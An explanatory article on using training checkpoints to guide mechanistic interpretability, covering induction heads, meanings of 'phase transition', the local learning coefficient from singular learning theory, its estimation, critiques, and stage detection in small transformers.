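# Using Developmental Stages in Training to Decide Where to Interpret a Neural Network

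## Why training history might show where to look in a model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs, part by part. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, numbers that start out random and that training gradually adjusts. A language model trains by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text, and the loss measures how bad those predictions are. Each training step computes the loss on one batch of text and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. The standard procedure is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Developers periodically save copies of the weights, called checkpoints.

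Interpretability researchers usually study only a model's last checkpoint. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that most studies of internal mechanisms cover a single model, and often a single checkpoint. Earlier checkpoints show when each part of the model formed. If some parts formed in short bursts, these checkpoints might show researchers which parts to study first, and at which points in training.

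Researchers need a guide to where to look because a finished model has too many parts to explain one by one. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which keep a vector of numbers for each token position in the text and update these vectors layer by layer. Together, the vectors are called the residual stream, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe as a shared channel in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Every component reads from the stream and adds its output back, so the stream after any layer equals the input plus the sum of all the components' outputs so far.

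Two kinds of component write to each position. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each position on its own, while an attention head moves information from earlier positions to later ones. The head computes a query vector q_t for each position t and a key vector k_s for each position s up to and including t. The attention from t to s is proportional to exp(q_t · k_s / √d), where d is the number of entries in each vector. The head then adds information from these positions, weighted by attention, to position t.

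A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Circuits make the counting problem worse because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of components. A model with 1,000 attention heads, for example, has about 500,000 pairs of them. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, noted that frontier models often have hundreds of layers and billions or trillions of weights, and that both the depth and the MLPs make the exact circuitry hard to determine. Methods that search for circuits automatically are of limited help because most of them, according to Barez and colleagues, explain how a model produces one particular token, which leaves behaviour that unfolds over a long answer largely unexplained.

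### The induction circuit

The induction circuit is one of the simplest circuits, and the one researchers have followed most closely through training. If token B directly follows token A in a text and A appears again later, a model with this circuit will tend to predict B next. The circuit uses two attention heads in different layers.

The head in the earlier layer is a previous-token head, which attends from each position to the one just before it. At B's position, it attends to A and writes information about A into B's vector. That vector now contains information about both the current token, B, and the previous token, A.

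The head in the later layer is the induction head. At the second A, its query depends on the current token, A. Its keys depend on what the previous-token head wrote, so the key that best matches this query is at B, whose previous token was A. The induction head attends to B and copies its identity to the current position, which raises B's score as the next token.

This procedure works whatever A and B are, even in nonsense text, and Olsson and colleagues use that fact to define induction heads. They feed the model a random sequence of tokens and then repeat it. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and if its output raises the score of the token it attends to (copying). A head's prefix-matching score is its average attention to the correct earlier token. Olsson and colleagues also argue that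 softer versions of this circuit, which match similar tokens as well as identical ones, may account for most in-context learning, by which they mean that a model predicts tokens late in a text better than early ones. Their evidence for this claim is causal in small models and mostly correlational in large ones.

Even a circuit this simple can be hard to find by testing the parts of a finished model. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer without MLPs to label images from examples in its context. Several of the eight heads in the second layer became strong induction heads, and three previous-token heads in the first layer fed them in a many-to-many pattern. Switching off any one second-layer head barely changed accuracy, and switching off the strongest lowered it by only about one percentage point. The model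 reached 98 per cent accuracy with only that head active in the second layer, and also with only the other seven active. Someone who tested the heads by removing them one at a time could have concluded that most of the mechanism was unused.

Training history offers another way to choose where to look in a model. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form within a short window early in training, marked by a visible bump in the loss. The same research group had already discovered induction heads by taking apart finished two-layer models, and only afterwards looked for them in the training record. But a researcher who had never heard of induction heads could have noticed the bump, compared the checkpoints on either side of it and asked which heads had changed.

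### Three meanings of "phase transition"

Induction heads form during a window of training that Olsson and colleagues call a "phase change" and many others would call a "phase transition". The phrase has at least three meanings in this literature, and switching between them causes a lot of confusion.

The term most often describes the shape of a graph, in which a measured curve stays nearly flat, moves fast and flattens out again, tracing an S. A single smooth rule can produce such a curve without any sudden event. Suppose a model has just two weights, x and y, whose product should be 1, and its loss is ½(1 − xy)². Gradient descent changes x at the rate y(1 − xy) and y at the rate x(1 − xy), so each weight learns slowly while the other is small. If the two start out equal, their product p obeys the logistic equation dp/dt = 2p(1 − p). Starting from p = 0.0001, three equal stretches of time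 take p to 0.01, then to 0.5, then to 0.99. The loss drops by about 2 per cent in the first stretch, is a quarter of its starting value after the second and is close to zero after the third. An induction circuit resembles this toy model in that each of its two heads is presumably of little use until the other works.

"Phase transition" can also mean a reorganisation of the model's internal structure, such as a group of interchangeable heads taking on separate jobs. Evidence for this kind of transition has to come from inside the model, and it may not match the loss curve. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, the loss plateaued while the model guessed between the two labels in its context, then fell abruptly. By controlling selected activations throughout training, they separated three subcircuits. Each developed smoothly, but their interaction was enough to produce the sharp drop.

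Barez and colleagues describe a parallel case, grokking, in which a small network memorises its training examples, performs near chance on new ones for a long time, and then quite suddenly generalises. In networks that learn modular addition, the general-purpose circuit grows gradually throughout the plateau, and test accuracy jumps only once that circuit has displaced the memorised answers. A sharp curve is therefore weak evidence of a sharp internal change. Most internal changes are also too small to show in the overall loss, so a smooth curve does not show that nothing changed inside the network.

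The remaining meaning comes from Bayesian statistics and does not obviously concern training. A Bayesian learner keeps a probability distribution over all possible weights, called the posterior, rather than a single set of weights, and updates it as examples come in. Singular learning theory (SLT), the Bayesian theory of models in which many weight settings give the same loss, predicts that the posterior can change abruptly. With few examples, most of the probability is in a region of simple solutions with fairly high loss. Past some critical number of examples, it shifts to a region of more complex solutions with lower loss. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures this complexity.

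In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied a case small enough to check. Their network compresses six input features into two dimensions and then tries to reconstruct them. Its characteristic solutions are regular polygons, with a separate direction in the plane for each feature the network represents. A hexagon represents all six features, while a pentagon leaves one out. The hexagon has a lower loss (0.048 against 0.069) but is more complex. Chen and colleagues predicted from theory that the posterior would shift from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 examples, and when they sampled from it, they found the shift between 600 and 700. They never saw that shift in their SGD training runs. It may be possible but very unlikely at any given step, for instance because a barrier of high loss separates the two shapes.

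Chen and colleagues conclude that posterior shifts and abrupt transitions in training are not necessarily related. The posterior shifts as the number of examples grows, whereas a training curve follows a single point moving through weight space over training steps. They hypothesize that the abrupt transitions seen in training have underlying posterior shifts between the same two configurations, but they do not propose the converse. Their analysis of the toy network supports this hypothesis for all but two of the transitions they recorded, and was inconclusive for those two. The hypothesis remains a conjecture for large language models, so a jump in a training curve is not enough by itself to justify applying the vocabulary or theorems of SLT.

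### Studying a model through its development

The case for studying a model's past to understand it does not depend on phase transitions in any of these senses. Naomi Saphra, who researches the training dynamics of language models, made the general case in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023). She draws a comparison with evolutionary biology, where someone who studies only the living animal may invent a purpose for an organ that has lost its function. Saphra argues that SGD leaves similar remnants in networks, and that it is hard to distinguish them from working parts by analyzing only the final weights.

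Saphra's best example comes from image classifiers, some of whose neurons respond strongly to a single class of image, such as cats. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), she explains that networks perform better when researchers prevent such neurons from developing, even though the neurons looked like an obvious key to how the classifier works. Biderman and colleagues, Saphra among them, describe the neurons as a vestige of early training.

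Saphra recommends that researchers repeat any analysis of the final model on several earlier checkpoints. She grants that some claims need no training history, and that claims about causes need interventions as well as observation. Her argument is strongest as a way of testing an existing explanation. In the same year, a more ambitious programme investigated whether researchers could also use the training record to decide where to start, before they have an explanation to test.

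Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, proposed to organise interpretability around phase transitions. They wanted to detect when structural changes happen during training, trace each change to a subset of the weights, and place it among the structures the model already has. Researchers could then use the results to decide "when and where to look" with other interpretability tools. They would explain a network one transition at a time, much as a developmental biologist explains an organism by following the key steps from the embryo. Transitions in training and transitions of the posterior are at first sight different things, but Hoogland and colleagues conjectured that most of the former are also cases of the latter, because the geometry of the loss shapes both. They did not think that a network learns everything in transitions, but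 their working hypothesis was that it learns enough that way to make transitions useful for organising the work.

John Wentworth commented that Hoogland and colleagues had undersold the proposal. He argued that a model changes slowly enough between transitions for an observer to extrapolate, so transitions are when a safety monitor's predictions would fail. In a later review, Vanessa Kosoy doubted that transitions deserved the central place, since SLT might explain how networks generalise whether or not learning proceeds in jumps. Wentworth's point is a good reason to watch transitions, but it is less helpful to an interpreter, who needs the important structures to form there, not just the ones that are hard to predict.

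Many people now use "developmental interpretability" for any study that applies interpretability tools across training. As of 2025, the people who coined the term still reserve it for a narrower method, in which researchers model SGD as if it were an idealised Bayesian learner. They use SLT to derive predictions and measurement tools for that learner, then apply both to real training runs in the hope of finding previously unknown transitions.

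The wider practice of interpretability over time is older and does not depend on SLT. For example, *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses crosscoders, which map the internal features of different models into one shared set, to track how a concept's role changes between checkpoints. Barez and colleagues draw a similar distinction based on purpose: developmental interpretability aims to explain how structure forms, while the wider practice aims to forecast and steer what a model will become. Evidence that checkpoint comparisons work is therefore not necessarily evidence for the LLC, and most checkpoint comparisons would be unaffected if the Bayesian conjecture failed.

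### When stage detection would save effort

A developmental stage is a period of training between two boundaries defined by a stated signal, and stage detection is the search for those boundaries in measurements from checkpoints. Hoogland and colleagues listed four ways their programme might fail: transitions might account for too little of the important structure, they might happen too constantly for anyone to sort them, each might involve most of the model, or the structures might be too isolated from one another to explain the whole. The last concerns complete explanations. The other three bear directly on the choice of what to study, and together with some practical demands they suggest five conditions under which stage detection would save an interpreter work.

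1. Structure forms in bounded episodes. If a model builds most of its circuits slowly and all at once, no stretch of training is a better place to look than any other, and the same is true if abrupt changes never stop.

2. Researchers can detect the episodes without already knowing the mechanism. The prefix-matching score picks out induction heads very well, but only someone who knows what an induction head does would think of computing it. The loss and the LLC require no such knowledge.

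3. The signal points to particular components or particular data. A date on its own narrows the search in time and leaves every head and every MLP as a candidate.

4. The structure lasts into the final model. Otherwise the interpreter may end up with a careful account of something like the cat neurons, which explains a phase of training and little about the model that people use.

5. The measurements are affordable at the size of model that matters. Someone has to have saved the checkpoints and be willing to share them, which Saphra told Quanta Magazine companies rarely do, and every measurement has to run once per checkpoint instead of once. The sum to beat is the price of searching the finished model directly. For a sense of scale, Olsson and colleagues switched off attention heads more than 50,000 times in their study of 34 transformers over the course of training.

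## What the local learning coefficient measures and why it might mark stages

The loss can miss internal changes that mark developmental stages. The LLC measures how precisely the weights must keep their current values for the model to keep its current loss. If a new circuit replaces an old one and works equally well but tolerates less error in its weights, the loss stays flat and the LLC rises.

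### How the volume of low-loss weights shrinks

Start from a weight setting w* at a local minimum of the loss L, meaning here the average loss over the whole distribution of data. Consider all nearby settings whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than a small tolerance ε, and call their total volume V(ε). Lowering ε shrinks this volume, and the LLC describes how fast. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it as the number λ for which, as ε approaches zero,

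V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. When m is 1, the logarithm disappears, and halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ. Specifying the weights to half the error then takes λ more bits of information, which is the sense in which a higher LLC means a more complex solution.

Four small examples, each with its minimum at zero, show how the exponent behaves.

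| Loss | Volume within ε of the minimum | LLC | Multiplicity | Second derivatives at the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| w⁴ | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| x² + y² | πε | 1 | 1 | 2 in each direction |
| x²y² | 4ε^(1/2) · (1 + ½ log 1/ε) | 1/2 | 2 | all 0 |

When the tolerance falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the low-loss interval for w² shrinks from 0.2 to 0.02, while the interval for the flatter w⁴ shrinks only from 0.63 to 0.2. Each direction in which the loss curves like w² adds 1/2 to the LLC, so a minimum that curves this way in all d directions has an LLC of d/2. The loss x²y² is zero along both axes, so its low-loss settings form a cross. The table gives the cross's area inside the square from −1 to 1. The logarithm appears because the arms of the cross widen towards the centre.

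Sumio Watanabe, the founder of SLT, showed how to find the exponent for much more complicated losses. He used resolution of singularities, a theorem of algebraic geometry that guarantees a change of coordinates after which the loss is locally a product of even powers, with a factor u^(2k) for each coordinate u. The change also stretches volumes by a factor u^h for each coordinate, so each coordinate has a ratio (h + 1)/(2k). The LLC is the smallest of these ratios, and the multiplicity is the number of coordinates that tie for it. For x²y², both coordinates give 1/2. For x² + y², substituting x = u and y = uv turns the loss into u²(1 + v²) and stretches volumes by |u|, so the ratio is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which matches the area of the disc.

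The more familiar measure of flatness is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. As the table shows, the Hessian at the origin is zero for w⁴, as it would be for a loss that did not depend on w, although the LLCs are 1/4 and 0. It is also zero there for x²y², even though almost every direction away from the origin raises the loss. Older formulas for complexity use the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant, which is undefined if any direction is flat. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, computed Hessian statistics for a small transformer trained on regression problems and found none of the clear stage boundaries that the LLC showed.

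Curvature also depends on how a network stores a function. In many networks, doubling the weights and biases of one layer and halving the weights of the next changes the Hessian but leaves every output the same. The LLC does not change, because a smooth, reversible change of coordinates multiplies small volumes by a bounded factor, which does not affect the exponent.

Trained networks are very degenerate by this measure. Lau and colleagues estimated LLCs of around 1,000 for a digit classifier with 1.9 million weights, for which d/2 is over 900,000.

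### The free energy argument

After n examples, a Bayesian learner gives each weight setting w a probability proportional to φ(w) · exp(−nL_n(w)), where L_n is the average loss on those examples and φ is the prior, the distribution the learner started with. The integral of this expression over a region around w* is proportional to the region's share of the posterior. The region's free energy F is minus the logarithm of that integral, so the region with the lowest free energy is the most probable.

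Settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n contribute almost nothing to the sum. What remains is roughly exp(−nL_n(w*)) times the volume V(1/n), which shrinks like n^(−λ) when m is 1. Taking minus the logarithm gives the leading terms of Watanabe's free energy formula:

F ≈ nL_n(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + terms that do not grow with n

The loss term grows in proportion to n, while the complexity term grows only with log n, so complexity matters most when data are scarce. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.11 and an LLC of 10, while another has a loss of 0.10 and an LLC of 40. With 10,000 examples, the first two terms give free energies of about 1,192 and 1,368, so the simpler solution holds nearly all the probability. With 100,000 examples, they give about 11,115 and 10,461, and the lower-loss solution holds nearly all of it. The free energies are equal when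 0.01n = 30 log n, which happens near n = 31,000. The switch around that point is abrupt: the simpler solution is still about 100 times as probable as the other at 30,500 examples, but about 70 times less probable by 31,500.

This kind of switch requires the more accurate solution to be more complex. A solution with a lower loss and a lower LLC would have the lower free energy at every n, unless the smaller terms reversed the order. The theory therefore predicts transitions in which the loss falls and the LLC rises.

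### A network small enough to check

Researchers can best compare this theory with ordinary training in the toy model of superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Chen and colleagues' network has only 18 weights: two coordinates and a bias for each of its six features. Rotating the hexagon leaves the loss unchanged, while the other 17 directions all raise it, so the hexagon's LLC is 17/2, or 8.5. In the pentagon, the coordinates and bias of the unused feature are also free to vary, so only 14 directions raise the loss and the LLC is 7. Putting these values and the two losses into the free energy formula gives the predicted switch near 600 examples.

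The prediction also depends on one of the smaller terms, a constant for each polygon that Chen and colleagues calculated from the prior. Without it, the same equation would put the switch at about 445 examples. They say these constants are not well understood in general. The formula holds for large n, so a prediction that works at 600 examples is encouraging, but the experiment did not test the two leading terms alone.

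For the comparison with training, they ran SGD on 1,000 examples, starting from a slightly perturbed square, and estimated the LLC every 30 passes through the data. They chose this starting point to make transitions easier to see, but fewer than ten of 30 runs had one. In those runs, the loss settled on plateaus that matched the polygons and their variants. The estimated LLC jumped each time the loss dropped, a pattern they call "opposing staircases".

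So the theory described where training paused and which direction it moved, but not where it ended up. Some runs stopped at the pentagon or a close variant, although with 1,000 examples the free energy formula makes the hexagon more than a thousand times as probable.

### Estimating the LLC from a checkpoint

Nobody can measure the volume of low-loss settings directly in a space of millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead perturb the weights at random in a carefully chosen way and measure how much the loss rises on average:

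estimated LLC = nβ · [average of L_n(w) − L_n(w*)]

The average runs over weights w drawn from a localised posterior, whose density is proportional to

exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

The first term in the exponent favours weights with a low loss. The inverse temperature β controls how strongly, and a lower β lets the samples spread further. The second term pulls the samples back towards the checkpoint w* like a spring, and the localisation strength γ sets its stiffness.

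The inverse temperature β is set to 1/log n because Watanabe proved that, at this value, the average of nL_n(w) matches the leading terms of the free energy, nL_n(w*) + λ log n. Subtracting nL_n(w*) and dividing by log n leaves λ. The formula gives the correct λ in the small examples. Without the spring, the average of nβw² is exactly 1/2 when the loss is w², and the average of nβw⁴ is exactly 1/4 when the loss is w⁴.

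To draw the samples, Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise. Each step changes the weights by

(η/2) · [−nβ · gradient of the loss + γ(w* − w)] + random noise of variance η

where η is the step size and the gradient comes from a small batch of data. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Start the sampler at the checkpoint.
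2. At each step, record the loss on a batch and update the weights.
3. Continue until the recorded losses have levelled off, and discard everything before that point.
4. Average the remaining losses, subtract the loss of the checkpoint itself, and multiply by n/log n.

Each sampling step takes about as much computation as a training step. Lau and colleagues ran 50,000 sampling steps per estimate for their largest test networks and kept the last tenth.

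The spring is a practical substitute for a hard boundary around the minimum. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the two give the same answer for suitable values of γ, but nobody has proved it. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) gives the usual rule of thumb that the sampled region should be large enough to capture the minimum's volume but small enough to exclude neighbouring minima. Too stiff a spring biases the estimate. For the loss w², the estimate becomes ½ · nβ/(nβ + γ/2), which falls towards zero as γ grows. The same γ causes more bias in directions where the loss curves more weakly.

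### From a curve to stage boundaries

Estimating the LLC at many checkpoints gives a curve over training. If training resembled the Bayesian process, the curve would be flat while the model stayed near one solution and change when the model moved to another. Hoogland and colleagues expect changes between solutions to be more gradual in larger models but still separated by brief pauses, which they use as boundaries between stages.

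They smooth the curve lightly with a Gaussian process, a statistical method for fitting smooth curves to noisy points, and then compute its slope with respect to the logarithm of training time. They place a boundary wherever the size of the slope reaches a local minimum below a small threshold. The stages are therefore periods of change separated by plateaus.

The choices in this rule can move the boundaries, and more smoothing or a lower threshold will remove some of them. Using logarithmic time also matters, because the same change per step produces a slope 50 times as steep at step 50,000 as at step 1,000. A slow drift late in training can therefore prevent the rule from finding a plateau where a graph in ordinary time would look almost flat.

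The rule also counts periods of falling LLC as stages, but the leading terms of the free energy formula behind it predict only rises. Hoogland and colleagues note that the smaller terms may matter too. Until someone calculates those terms, a stage with a falling LLC is an empirical finding that the theory does not explain.

Refined LLCs restrict the measurement to one component or one kind of data. They are meant to show where a change occurs, which a curve for the whole model does not.

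### How far to trust the estimates

Exact LLCs are known for very few models and for no transformers. Even much simpler networks are difficult. For example, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives only upper bounds at the singular points of three-layer networks. Researchers therefore test the estimator on deep linear networks, which multiply the input by a series of matrices with no nonlinearity in between. Such a network computes the same function as a single matrix, but its loss has many degenerate minima, and Miki Aoyagi derived their smallest learning coefficient exactly.

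Lau and colleagues found close agreement with Aoyagi's values in networks of up to 100 million weights. But the comparison was flawed because the formula gives the lowest LLC among all the best solutions, and they measured the LLC at randomly chosen ones. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) built a stricter benchmark by generating solutions whose individual LLCs they could calculate. They used the most degenerate solutions possible in networks of roughly 100,000 to 100 million weights. They also used more typical solutions, but only in networks of up to about 10,000 weights, because the exact calculation is infeasible for larger ones.

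Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers. Each gave the right answer on average at some step size, but for plain SGLD, many runs at those step sizes broke down numerically. Two adaptive samplers, which adjust each weight's step size based on its recent gradients, were accurate over a wider range and better at ranking solutions correctly. Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend one of these, SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning, partly because its failures are easy to notice, whereas plain SGLD can return a plausible but wrong number with no warning.

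The estimation errors depend on how degenerate the solution is, which is the most worrying result for stage detection. Plain SGLD's estimates were accurate at typical solutions and consistently too low at the most degenerate ones, while the adaptive samplers' estimates were too high at typical solutions. The plateau rule depends only on the shape of the curve, so a constant error would not matter much, but an error that changes as the model becomes more or less degenerate can distort that shape.

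Deep linear networks also lack some kinds of degeneracy. Their LLC is always half the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of best solutions. In other models it can be lower. For w⁴ it is 1/4, while counting directions would give 1/2. The benchmark therefore does not test the estimator on minima like that of w⁴. There is also no proof that the samplers should work. Existing convergence theorems assume limits on how fast the gradient grows, and Hitchcock and Hoogland show that deep linear networks with more than one layer violate those limits.

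In the toy model of superposition, the method is harder to apply during training than to a single known solution. After tuning, Chen and colleagues estimated 7.7 for the pentagon and 9.0 for the hexagon, against true values of 7 and 8.5. They used step sizes that differed by a factor of 100 between shapes and discarded sampling runs that escaped to a lower loss. Nobody can tune this way for an unknown sequence of solutions, so they used one setting throughout the training runs. At the most degenerate shapes the estimates were negative, which a true LLC cannot be, although the order of the shapes was still correct.

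A more basic difficulty is that the LLC is defined only at a local minimum, and a checkpoint from the middle of training is rarely at one. The estimator still returns a number there. On a constant slope with gradient g, for example, the samples drift downhill and the estimate is −(nβg)²/γ. A change in the slope of the loss can therefore look like a change in degeneracy. Increasing γ makes this effect smaller but doesn't make the checkpoint a minimum. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge the problem and report stable estimates throughout training once the localisation was strong enough. This stability shows that the measurement is repeatable, but not that it equals the LLC.

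The estimates are more convincing as comparisons than as absolute values. When Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum, the estimated LLC fell and test accuracy rose, even though the training loss reached zero in most of the runs. They kept the sampler settings fixed within each set of runs, and they recommend comparing models only under shared conditions like these. Comparisons between checkpoints from a single run meet that requirement better than most.

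### Objections to SLT as a theory of training

Even a perfect estimate of the local learning coefficient would not explain why a theory of Bayesian inference should describe SGD. In the toy network, training can stay at a solution after the posterior has shifted away from it. In a review, Vanessa Kosoy asked for a closer look at how transitions in training differ from those of the posterior. Kosoy thought that SLT was still missing important pieces, but that with them it would become the theory for understanding deep learning.

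In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Joar Skalse (2023) disputed a more ambitious claim, that SLT explains why neural networks perform well on new data. He objected that the theory works in the limit of infinite data and says too little about which functions the weights encode. In the post's main example, a Bayesian learner with 15 parameters fits fourth-degree polynomials. The learner satisfies the theory's assumptions but favours functions that a person would consider less plausible.

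Lau and colleagues accept that the LLC measures complexity relative to a model, and give a starker example. A single weight w between 0 and 1 mixes two functions as w⁸f₁ + (1 − w⁸)f₂, where f₁ is very simple and f₂ is a random lookup table. For this model, the lookup table is the less complex solution, with an LLC of 1/16 compared with 1/2 for the simple function, because w can move a long way from 0 before the output changes noticeably.

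Other replies defended what the theorems do establish. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, pointed out that a Bayesian learner's expected error on new data approaches λ/n, so SLT does describe generalisation, though in a setting that most practitioners do not use. Daniel Murfet, a co-author of the LLC paper, argued in the discussion under Skalse's post that SLT comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all, but is far from explaining why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. He called SLT "not yet a theory of deep learning" and saw its present value in understanding phase transitions and emergent structure. Skalse agreed that it would probably be useful there.

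This criticism matters little for stage detection, which compares checkpoints of one architecture trained on one dataset and does not require the LLC to match an intuitive idea of simplicity.

Dmitry Vaintrob's objection is more serious for this purpose because it concerns whether the formula applies to realistic networks even when the learner is Bayesian. He argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that the number of examples needed to guarantee the formula could grow exponentially with the number of weights. The formula also requires exact degeneracy, which small imperfections in a real network will usually destroy. For example, the loss w⁴ + 0.001w² has an exact LLC of 1/2, since the w² term dominates very close to zero, but with 10,000 examples the estimator would return a value near 1/4. That estimate is arguably the more useful description of the loss at the scale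 the data can resolve, but it is not the quantity in Watanabe's theorem.

Vaintrob gives two cases in which SLT's predictions fail. The first is a network learning modular addition. A calculation confirmed by experiment shows that the leading part of its free energy comes from how weights are distributed across many neurons, rather than from the neighbourhood of any one degenerate solution. The second is the approximation of a large weight matrix by a product of two smaller ones. In real networks, the strengths of the matrix's independent components tend to decline gradually, with no gap between those that matter and those that are effectively zero. Without such a gap, the SLT formula is wrong about how fast the free energy grows.

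Murfet thinks that experiments have to settle whether the large-n formula applies, and that the formula has worked surprisingly well at small n in the toy model of superposition. But that network has 18 weights, and Vaintrob's argument is about networks with very many.

Vaintrob nevertheless values the measurements and proposes to interpret them as thermodynamics. On this interpretation, the estimated LLC is a heat capacity, which describes how a system's average energy responds to temperature, and it is meaningful whether or not the loss has exact singularities. A change in the curve still shows that the loss around the checkpoint has changed. However, the interpretation does not include the free energy argument's reason for expecting a plateau to separate two distinct solutions, so researchers have to justify the plateau rule by comparing its boundaries with changes they can measure in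 some other way.

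## Do detected stages match real changes in small, closely recorded models?

The plateau rule divides almost any training run into stages, whether or not anything important changed at the boundaries. Researchers can check the boundaries in models small enough to save very often and simple enough that some of their mechanisms are already known. In the earliest work of this kind, researchers had no LLC curve and used the loss and direct measurements of attention to date the formation of induction heads.

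### Dating the formation of induction heads

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning throughout the training of their 34 transformers, as the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there until training ended. (A nat is a unit of loss based on the natural logarithm. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.) For the largest models, the rise took up only 1 or 2 per cent of training.

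Prefix-matching scores rose in the same window. The loss curve also had a bump there, the only stretch of training in which the curve grew steeper. One-layer models, which cannot build the two-head circuit, showed none of these changes.

One of the measurements required no knowledge of induction heads. Olsson and colleagues recorded each checkpoint's loss on the same 10,000 tokens and reduced these losses to two dimensions, so that each model's training could be plotted as a path. The paths turned sharply during the window. The team then compared predictions from before and after the turn on the opening of the first Harry Potter book, and found that most of the differences were in repeated text. The models had become better at completing "Dursley" once the name had appeared, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". A newcomer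 could have learned from this comparison what kind of text to study, but the team already knew the mechanism, so their work does not show how much it would have helped someone who didn't.

Changes that happen at the same time may also share a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that a model might develop a general ability to combine its layers at this point, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms together. They had only 15 checkpoints for the large models, so unrelated changes could easily have appeared simultaneous.

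To test the connection, they changed the architecture. An induction head needs keys that contain information about the previous token, and normally a head in an earlier layer has to supply it. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes neighbouring keys by itself:

new k_j = σ(α) · k_j + (1 − σ(α)) · k_(j−1)

Here k_j is the ordinary key at position j, α is a number that the head learns during training, and σ converts α to a value between 0 and 1. If induction heads cause the jump in in-context learning, this change should make the jump appear in one-layer models and happen earlier in deeper ones. Both predictions were correct. The change affected large models less, so the evidence for them is weaker. The experiment identifies the simplest mechanism that produces the jump, but large models may also use others.

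In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning, and this remained true until the end of training. Induction heads in these models therefore form within a limited period and persist, which meets two of the conditions for stage detection to be useful.

### A progress measure that depends on the mechanism

The prefix-matching score is a progress measure, a number that tracks a particular structure as it forms. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) designed other progress measures for a one-layer transformer that learns to add two numbers modulo 113, a standard case of grokking, or delayed generalisation.

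Nanda and colleagues first worked out how the finished network adds. It represents each input a by cos(wa) and sin(wa) for a few frequencies w. It uses trigonometric identities to combine two inputs, a and b, and scores each possible answer c with a sum of terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)). These terms all reach their maximum when c is the correct answer.

Knowing the frequencies made it possible to split the network's outputs into two parts. The "restricted" loss uses only the part at these frequencies, and the "excluded" loss uses the rest. Well before the network could answer new examples correctly, the restricted loss was falling and the excluded loss on the training examples was rising. Test performance jumped later, as weight decay, a pressure towards smaller weights, removed the memorised answers.

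Nobody could have computed these measures without first analysing the finished network, whereas the LLC requires no such analysis.

### Ten stages in two transformers

The most detailed test of the plateau rule is in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2025), the journal version of the study that introduced the rule. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues used the LLC to divide the training of two models into stages, then looked for changes in behaviour and structure that coincided with each stage.

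The first is a language model with about 3 million weights, two layers of eight attention heads, and no MLPs. This design was chosen to allow comparison with earlier work on induction heads. The model trained for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens. Checkpoints were saved every 10 steps, but most of the analysis used every tenth checkpoint.

The second model has about 50,000 weights in two layers with MLPs, and learns to do linear regression from examples in its context. Each sequence uses a new hidden vector t of four numbers and contains up to eight pairs (x, y), where y is t · x plus noise. The model predicts each y from the pairs before it. It trained for 500,000 steps, with 190 checkpoints.

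| Stage | Last step | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What changed in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Learns which token tends to follow the current one |
| Language 2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Learns common longer sequences and starts to use position |
| Language 3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads form |
| Language 4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
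| Language 5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change found |
| Regression 1 | 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Learns the best prediction that ignores the context |
| Regression 2 | 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learns to use the examples in the context |
| Regression 3 | 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Many normalisation weights shrink to zero; predictions for unusually large inputs get worse |
| Regression 4 | 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The shrinkage continues and spreads to earlier layers |
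| Regression 5 | 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | No significant change found |

Neither the losses nor the LLC changes are comparable between the two models. The language model's loss is in nats and the regression model's is squared error, and the LLC sampler ran at a different temperature for each model.

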